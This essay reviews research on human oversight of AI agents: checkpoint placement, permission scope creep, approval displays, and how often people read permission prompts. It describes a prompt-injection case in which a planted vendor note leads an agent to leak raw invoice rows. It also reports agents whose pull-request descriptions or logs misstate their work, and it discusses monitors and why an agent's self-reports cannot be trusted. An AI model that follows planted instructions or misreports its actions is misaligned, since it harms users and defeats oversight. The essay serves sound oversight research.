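A long task may need checkpoints even if none of its steps is dangerous, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checkpoints so that the user gets a correct result in the least time.

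The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Checking every step wasn't popular either, and one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if that was required.

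To see the trade-off, suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a 12-step task. In this example, which uses timings from one of their simulations, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one past step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10.

- With one check at the end, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes eleven, which takes 116 seconds.
- With checks after steps 4, 8 and 12, she inspects two steps and the agent redoes three. Including the two additional checks, this takes 56 seconds.

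If the mistake is in step 12, the totals are 46 and 42 seconds. The agent redoes only one step either way, and the extra checks take the user nearly as long as she saves on the search.

Nobody knows in advance where the mistake will be, so the method weights each possibility by its probability. If each step is correct with probability p, the first mistake falls on the mth step after a checkpoint with probability p^(m − 1)(1 − p). At 91% per step, four steps are all correct 69% of the time, and twelve are all correct 32%. A program works backwards from the end of the task. At each point, it calculates the expected remaining time for every possible next checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint with the shortest time. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a task less reliable, the program put more checkpoints among them. It used fewer checkpoints when checks took longer.

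In a test of the method, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Overall, 81% of participants preferred having the checkpoints.

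These savings depend on the agent making mistakes. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, and the checkpoint positions were chosen on the assumption that the agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without one. Checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent, and if the agent made no mistakes, every additional check would waste time.

The method also assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right. In the earlier sessions, participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, it wasn't clear whether the agent's choice of hotel counted as a mistake.

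Time is a poor measure for the cancellation letters, because the assistant can't redo a letter that the supplier has already read. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is. An agent may need to stop because an error is likely or because it would be serious, and users may consider only the second reason. For example, one participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for groceries, although agents often failed at the shopping task.

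### One button for the whole batch

Suppose the assistant prepares 20 letters and gives the manager two buttons, "Send all" and "Reject all". If each letter has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, only 36% of batches will have none. A manager who insists on a perfect batch will reject nearly two out of three, and each rejected batch will contain more than 18 good letters on average.

The manager will probably start letting small mistakes through, just as the developer had reason to accept the unwanted tax calculation along with the date fix. The software could instead let the manager remove or edit individual letters, while keeping together any that depend on each other.

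Routine items can also hide important ones. If the assistant lists all 60 steps in the order it took them, the six letters are scattered among dozens of spreadsheet changes. Listing the letters separately would make them much easier to notice.

When the items are alike, though, a batch can be easier to check than a series of prompts. If the assistant has written 40 payment reminders from one template, the manager can read the template once and then scan a list of names and amounts. A demand for £90,000 stands out among bills for a few hundred pounds, but she might not notice it if each amount were on a separate screen. A reminder addressed to the wrong customer wouldn't stand out in either format.

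Late discovery is harder to fix with a better display. Suppose the assistant took "no longer uses" to mean "hasn't ordered from in three months", so its list includes the company that supplies the Christmas boxes. If the manager finds out after step 60, no letter will have gone out, but the assistant will have to choose the suppliers again and rewrite some of the letters. A checkpoint when the assistant first listed the six suppliers would have caught the misunderstanding before it wrote any letters.

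Some finished work is worth keeping despite its flaws. In two of the sessions that Zhou and colleagues observed, participants downloaded a file with minor errors and corrected it themselves instead of having the agent redo it.

For this job, the manager could approve the list of suppliers first and then review the six letters together, with the option to edit or remove each one. She would make two main decisions, and the assistant could do all the reading without interrupting her.

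### Permissions wider than the user meant

When the first cancellation letter appears, the manager may also see an option like "Don't ask again". If she chooses it, she probably means to let the assistant send the other five letters. But if the software records a general permission to send email, the assistant could answer a customer next month and attach a confidential contract without asking her.

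Wang and colleagues call this gradual widening "scope creep". Each "always allow" adds to what the agent can do, and the software offers few ways to reverse this. They count only two systems that support narrowing permissions, although they mention elsewhere that Claude Code users can do so by editing its settings. They found no system that showed users how permissions had accumulated during a session.

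Some of Claude Code's rules limit the problem. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the effect of "don't ask again" depends on the type of tool. Approval to modify files, for example, lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic says Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule herself. Anthropic also says that rules forbidding an action apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts, so a developer can set a limit that remains when the mode changes.

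Showing the whole rule prevents hidden permissions, but the user can still misjudge what the rule makes possible. Suppose a developer permanently allows the command that runs her project's tests. The agent can also edit the test files, so she has in effect allowed it to run any code it puts in them. She could miss this even if she read the whole prompt, which named the command accurately.

The prompt could offer the manager a narrower choice, such as "Allow emails to these six suppliers until 5 p.m. today". She is unlikely to write such a rule herself, but she would recognise it as what she meant.

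## Does the proposal show what will actually happen?

A well-chosen unit of approval helps the manager only if she can see what she is approving. A proposal has faithful presentation when its display matches what approving it will do, including side effects. The display can fail in four ways, which the table illustrates with one of the cancellation letters.

| What goes wrong | With the cancellation letter |
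|---|---|
| The display is accurate but unreadable | She sees a command with a contract number and can't tell which supplier it concerns |
| The display omits a side effect | Sending the letter also closes the supplier's account in the purchasing system |
| The agent's summary is wrong | The summary gives the end date as 31 March, but the letter gives 31 January |
| The action changes after approval | The assistant rewrites the letter after she approves it and sends the new version |

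If she opened the letter and read it carefully, she would see the wrong date, but not the closed account or the later rewrite, because neither appears on the screen.

### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

Uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports on coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected. The prompts showed users a command, but users needed to know what it would do to their files.

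In one example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a small file. The approval prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, stops with an error if it doesn't, replaces the word, and then searches the file for both the old word and the new one. Someone who reads shell scripts can work out that this changes one word, but anyone else has to approve it on trust. One of the answers would also let the agent use the same editing command again without asking.

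Short commands can be just as uninformative, like the build command that exposed the developer's key. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt shows none of that code.

A diff of the changed word would be much easier to judge than the script. But the software needs the command's effect to produce a diff, and the most reliable way to get it is to run the command. The staging area that Zhong and colleagues built allows this for files, but for a letter or a payment the software has to predict the effect beforehand.

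Users who approve prompts they can't interpret may be blamed for the result. If a script deletes a user's files, for example, the log will show that the user approved it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns of this risk when companies rely on users as the safety mechanism without giving them enough visibility or control.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes the approval prompt describes the next action accurately, but the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor.

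1. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions.
2. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A user could check all of this, approve the request, and still send what she had prohibited. An honest mistake could lead to the same request, such as the agent exporting the raw rows because that was easier than calculating totals.

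Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when the user can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a proposed display, draws on a record of where each file came from. Before the agent sends report.csv, the ledger quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. A short statement above the approval buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded events that support the statement. The ledger doesn't label the request a violation, so the user still has to compare it with her restriction.

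### Testing the ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions about requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. This produced 960 decisions, with 120 about unsafe requests and 120 about harmless ones for each interface.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
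|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The same, with details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The above, the user's instruction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

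People approved 66 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger, so most of the improvement came from showing them more evidence.

Organising the evidence in a ledger may well reduce unsafe approvals, but Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that it makes no difference. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, they estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

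More evidence also made the job harder. Decisions took more than twice as long with the log as with the conventional prompt, and they were only about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. On a standard workload scale, ratings rose from 27 with the conventional prompt to 44 with the log and 43 with the ledger.

People using the ledger also refused slightly more harmless requests, which would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people approve at the same rates as in the study. Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests, block about 58 more harmless ones, and add nearly five hours of reading. That is worth it if the unsafe requests would leak confidential invoices, but not if they would only put notes in the wrong folder. People who rarely see an unsafe request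 may also check less carefully.

The ledger had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. With either display, people approved 7 of 30 such requests. A single statement may leave out too much of the chain, though 30 decisions are too few to be sure.

The volunteers saw only correct statements. In practice, the monitoring software must detect a forbidden consequence before the ledger can show it. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown.

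Hossain and colleagues also had the monitor block any action that it flagged or couldn't assess. They tested this with two small language models, each in 120 runs with an attack. Runs in which an unsafe action went through fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

A pull request contains a diff and a description, and a hurried reviewer may rely on the description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They automatically scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the task. They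 flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as strong mismatches.

The researchers then classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained placeholder or generic text. The omissions are probably more dangerous than the false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will find it missing but has no reason to look for a change the description never mentions.

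The 1.7% is a rough estimate. When Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, it detected only 55% of the strong mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

People accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 3% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and labels that mark unfinished work, which suggests that people rejected many of the flagged pull requests because there was nothing finished to merge, rather than because they caught a misleading description.

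Flagged pull requests that people accepted took an average of 56 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for unflagged ones. But only 115 flagged pull requests were merged, and the study can't show that the descriptions caused the delay.

Most agents' descriptions are at least about the right code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how similar descriptions were in meaning to their diffs and found that agents' descriptions matched about as closely as people's. But a description can score high and still be false. If a diff adds a limit of 100 invoices, the description "removes a limit of 100 invoices" is about the right code but gets the change backwards.

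With a pull request, the reviewer can at least compare the description with the diff. In other tasks, the user may read only the agent's account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a web agent ordering food logged that it had added three items to the cart. The user believed this, but the cart contained only two items.

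### Displays that raise false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks. Of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 10 gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. Participants found the agent's long log of steps repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

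The second study tested three shorter displays of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display was tested on different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent looked up ticket prices and multiplied them by four visits, and the user may agree with every step without noticing that one price was a guess.

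In the third study, the researchers compared an improved checklist with the ordinary log. The checklist marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the evidence. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the log, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

Their accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% with the log, but they didn't find any more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. With the checklist, their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

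The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's log. If the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, which repeated the mistake in a more convincing form. With the ledger, whose statements came from records and were always correct, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the chronological log. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that a clear display makes people more confident whether or not its source is correct.

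Passing tests can also give people false confidence in a proposed change. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

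Participants' average rating of how thoroughly they had checked was 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it, while their average confidence was high in both cases. Asking users "Are you sure?" on an approval screen may therefore reveal less than asking what they have checked.

### When the action changes after approval

Even when the display is accurate and the user reads it carefully, what happens can differ from what they approved. Suppose the manager approves emailing a file called terms.pdf to a supplier. Before the email goes out, another part of the same job saves a newer version under that name. If the software recorded only the filename she approved, the supplier gets a document she has never seen.

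*Approval Laundering* (2026) examined cases where the action a coding agent executed differed from the one that was approved. In the paper's tests, a signed token that tied each approval to specific details removed some of these mismatches but not others.

For the supplier's document, the software could keep an exact copy of what the manager approved and compare it with the file just before sending. If anything has changed, it should ask her again. This would produce some tedious prompts, such as when only the date in the footer has changed. The software also can't control things other people can change. If she approves an email to a mailing list, the list's owner could add a competitor to the list before the email is sent.

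### What a faithful display costs

These studies support several requirements for an approval display, but each makes the display harder to build or use.

| Requirement | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the user's original instruction | She can judge the action without relying on memory | It takes up space and doesn't help if she never stated the restriction |
| Show recorded actions instead of the agent's account | Mistakes in the agent's account don't reach the display | Every tool has to supply records, which can be long and technical |
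| Tie approval to the exact action | The software can't apply her consent to something else | She gets another prompt when a detail changes |
| Link each claim to evidence | She can check the claims she doubts | Checking takes time, and the links may reassure people who don't open them |
| Show gaps as gaps | She knows what nobody has checked | She gets more questions, or the software blocks more legitimate work |

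The user's instruction helps software as well as people judge an agent's actions. When Hossain and colleagues removed it from the monitor's checks, the monitor found 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. Sending invoices to an auditor is normal business and is forbidden here only because the user asked for totals. A general warning about sensitive files would therefore interrupt many legitimate requests.

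But an instruction can be incomplete. If she says "send the auditor the totals" and forgets to add "only", the reviewer can't tell from a quote of her exact words that the raw rows are a problem.

Records are only useful if they cover enough of the agent's work. With records of only part of that work, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Blocking everything it couldn't assess lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%, from 83% with full records. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a note about the missing evidence. This would let more legitimate work through but give the person more prompts to read.

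One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. In the aquarium task, a line such as "Youth price not found, so this figure is an estimate" would have warned users that the total was unreliable. The agent had made the estimate itself, so it could easily have included this warning. It is harder to warn users when an agent never visits the page with the residents' discount, since its records may contain nothing about a discount.

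Links to evidence help less if people treat the links themselves as proof. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained, "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Other participants overlooked some of the linked screenshots. If a claim has six sources, the display should at least open the most important one.

Designers also have to decide how much of this work to leave to the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined little effort for users, formally defined rules and enforcement that didn't depend on an AI's judgement. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 tended either to ask for approval often or to rely on automatic reviewers that gave users little information or control.

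### Why the display shouldn't depend on the agent's word

The hardest case is when the agent, or an attacker who planted text in something it reads, benefits if the user misunderstands an approval request. If the agent also writes the description of its action, that description may mislead the user into approving it, and even a user who reads every word could see no sign of a problem.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person isn't a meaningful control if she is given the wrong evidence or is brought in after the consequential change. She also needs an independent basis for judging the action. A fuller explanation from the agent doesn't provide one, because the agent also made the request.

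In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate recorder logs what the agent does, including the exact file and recipient. The monitor never uses the agent's account of its own actions. The design assumes that an attacker may influence the agent but can't change the user's instruction, the recorder or the software that blocks actions. If the agent could edit the log, the log would be no more reliable than the agent's own account.

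A separate recorder doesn't guarantee a complete display. It may miss the effects of an unfamiliar tool, and the monitor may fail to connect the events the recorder captures. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor against one fixed set of attacks adapted to it, it found 60 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. They don't claim that it would withstand attackers who keep changing their approach.

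Users of the ledger also have to trust a new summary, and nobody has tested whether they would notice if it were wrong. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately incorrect and incomplete statements, because an error stated confidently could cause the automation bias that the ledger is supposed to prevent.

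## Do people read the permission prompts they approve?

Even an accurate permission prompt protects the user only if she reads it and recognises when the action is dangerous. Nearly all the evidence on whether people do this comes from coding tools.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

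The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its auto mode classifier, which allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
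|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Testers refused 5% of those, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. So people who read as little as these testers did would add almost nothing as a second check.

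Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so we can't tell from the 89% alone whether this one distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. In a post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

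### Why did so few testers refuse?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed about the same.

The usual explanation for such a decline is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that recurs. This explanation comes from research on security warnings, some of which Hossain and colleagues summarise. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and few understood them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept a consent dialog by reflex when it looks like familiar boilerplate. Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied habituation with brain scans and found less of it when the appearance of warnings kept changing. Akhawe and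 Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design, so people don't inevitably ignore them.

But habituation during the session explains only a small part of Anthropic's result. If testers had kept refusing 17% of commands to the end, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and still approved the other 874.

Even the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks without reading gets through more prompts in an hour, so the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap.

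Some testers may have read the command and not minded, since it would only wipe a practice project rather than their own, and refusing it would mostly delay the session. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it's hard to say whether the artificial setting made the testers look better or worse.

Others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic describes the participants as "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, but neither description indicates how well they understood shell commands.

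Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It builds the classifier, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most of its plans. The results would be more convincing if someone else had chosen the commands, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to doubt the counts. If the planted commands resembled those the classifier's developers had designed it to block, it would have scored better than on unfamiliar ones.

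### An experiment with everyday tasks

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things such as email, purchases and files. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

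One group approved or refused each action. Another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and accessing private information.

People with standing rules blocked 97 of their agents' 245 overreach actions, or about 40%. People asked to approve each action blocked about 60%, and the automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

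That 60% is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the task was easier. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They saw 18 prompts at most, in ordinary language, and had practised on examples beforehand. The two results suggest that the rate at which people catch bad actions depends on how often those actions occur and how the software describes them, among other things.

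Yan's results are also relevant to the idea that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. That idea was the only reason for showing the manager six prompts instead of sixty in the earlier calculation with the cancellation letters. People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, yet they approved a larger share of the overreach than people who saw all 18. In the group with standing rules, 148 overreach actions went through, 133 because a participant approved them when asked and only 15 because of an "allow" rule.

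Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decisions. It isn't clear why they then approved more. Perhaps people who set their own rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

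### What should an independent replication measure?

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for companies that rely on human approval. The company plants proposals that contain a serious error. If a reviewer approves one, the company's software intercepts it before it takes effect. The company also records how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

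A replication of Anthropic's experiment could combine these measures with a few others.

| What to do | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Show the planted command after a number of prompts chosen at random, and keep everyone at the same pace | Whether attention declines or careless people just see more prompts |
| Count the harmless commands that people and the classifier refuse | Whether either can tell the difference |
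| Record the time spent on the prompt, and ask afterwards what it said | Whether people didn't read the command or didn't understand it |
| Run the test in people's own projects as well as in a practice one | Whether they are more careful with something to lose |
| Describe the command's effects to some people and show others only its text | Whether a better display would help |
| Have someone outside the company choose the commands | Whether the classifier's 89% holds for unfamiliar dangers |

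The third row matters most for designers. If people don't read prompts, the software should show fewer of them. But if people read the prompts and don't understand them, showing fewer won't help, and the software needs to explain what the command will do.

The planted commands would have to be rare, because someone who catches one will look for the next and no longer behave as she normally would at work. Each participant would therefore provide perhaps one useful observation, so a good replication would need about as many participants as the original study.

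### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code, and argues that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

But a careful reader would also approve most prompts if most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare serious actions are. It examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If permission prompts had the same mix, a user who refused every irreversible action and nothing else would approve 99.2% of them. A 97% approval rate is therefore not enough to tell whether someone reads the prompts.

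The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also request fewer bad actions, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of users.

Users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be right, since plans come up less often and are written in ordinary language. But a rejection may only be a request for revision, as when a developer likes four steps out of five and sends the plan back to have the fifth changed.

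A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a developer dislikes 3% of an agent's individual decisions. If each plan combined 16 decisions, she would dislike something in 39% of plans while paying no more attention than she pays to a prompt. A high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans. Participants in He and colleagues' study mostly trusted the flawed plans.

### Users who switch the prompts off

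A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, so users in those sessions have no prompts to read.

Many other users have standing rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for the shell, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A rule for Python is almost as broad as one for every shell command, because the agent can delete files with Python too. If these percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

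Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That includes people who clicked it once for a harmless test command as well as people who have turned off every check, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

Bypassing the checks can be sensible. A developer who runs an agent in a disposable sandbox with no passwords in it has little to lose, though the published figures don't separate her from someone who runs one without checks on a laptop full of customer data. But in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged or leaked files that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had set the agent to run without asking. The researchers say these users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

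### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys can ask people about work on their own projects, but they depend on honest answers and accurate memories. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests and could choose more than one answer.

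| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 48% |
| I skim them | 34% |
| I check which file the request names | 32% |
| I look at the command or title | 25% |
| I approve by default | 21% |
| I have become less careful over time | 34% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 77% |

The respondents are probably less careful than these answers suggest. In another question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Still, a third admitted they had become less careful, which fits the habituation explanation. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept seeing the same kinds of request, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

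Most respondents also said they don't treat all requests alike. If they do slow down for deletions and unexpected requests, paying little attention to routine prompts matters less. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many people don't slow down even for a clearly dangerous command, but its participants were not these respondents and were working on someone else's project.

A request can also look routine when it isn't. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. Deadlines make such mistakes more likely. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating, testing and shipping the code, and said, "I'm not going to read anything".

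The respondents were unpaid and came from professional contacts, social media and online forums. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to volunteer. The survey also didn't record which tools respondents used, so it can't show whether some prompts get more attention than others.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both code review and permission requests over five weeks in August and September 2026. Just over half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

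One reason may be that permission requests interrupt developers in the middle of other work. A developer can review a diff later, but she has to predict what a command will do before the agent can continue.

The 61% includes any developer who often approves at least one of the survey's seven types of action without checking. Someone who does this only for internet access counts the same as someone who does it for everything. The shares for single types were lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Quick approval of a familiar, harmless action may also be reasonable.

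Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more carefully. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The survey can't show whether developers heard about the problems before or after they began approving actions without close review, so it doesn't establish that warnings make people careless. But telling developers about past accidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review carefully.

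Developers may also lack the energy to review carefully before approving. Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Respondents most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written, keep track of changes across files and sessions, and deal with not knowing whether the work was correct and complete.

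Like the other survey, this one doesn't show how common these habits are among developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the paid survey site Prolific, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who finished implausibly fast. They also didn't ask whether respondents had set standing rules, so a developer who had already allowed all her routine commands answered the same question as one who saw every prompt.

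### Do experienced users watch instead?

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by watching it run and interrupting when something looks wrong.

In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The study also measured how often users interrupted Claude during a turn, which is the work it does between one message from the user and the next. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, but more experienced users did so in about 9%.

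Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee agents, but have switched from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because a developer who has seen an agent run the same tests a hundred times learns more from watching where the work is going than from approving another run.

The figures don't show that monitoring replaces what approval was meant to provide, though. Users on auto-approval have to correct the agent by interrupting it instead of refusing a prompt, so some increase in interruptions is inevitable. That increase may be too small to make up for the lost refusals. If a turn contained five prompts and users refused 3% of them, 14% of turns would include a refusal, but interruptions rose by only about 4 percentage points. The figure of five prompts per turn is invented, and a proper comparison would need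 the actual number.

People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions also differ from those who try it ten times. They may give it harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely they supervise it.

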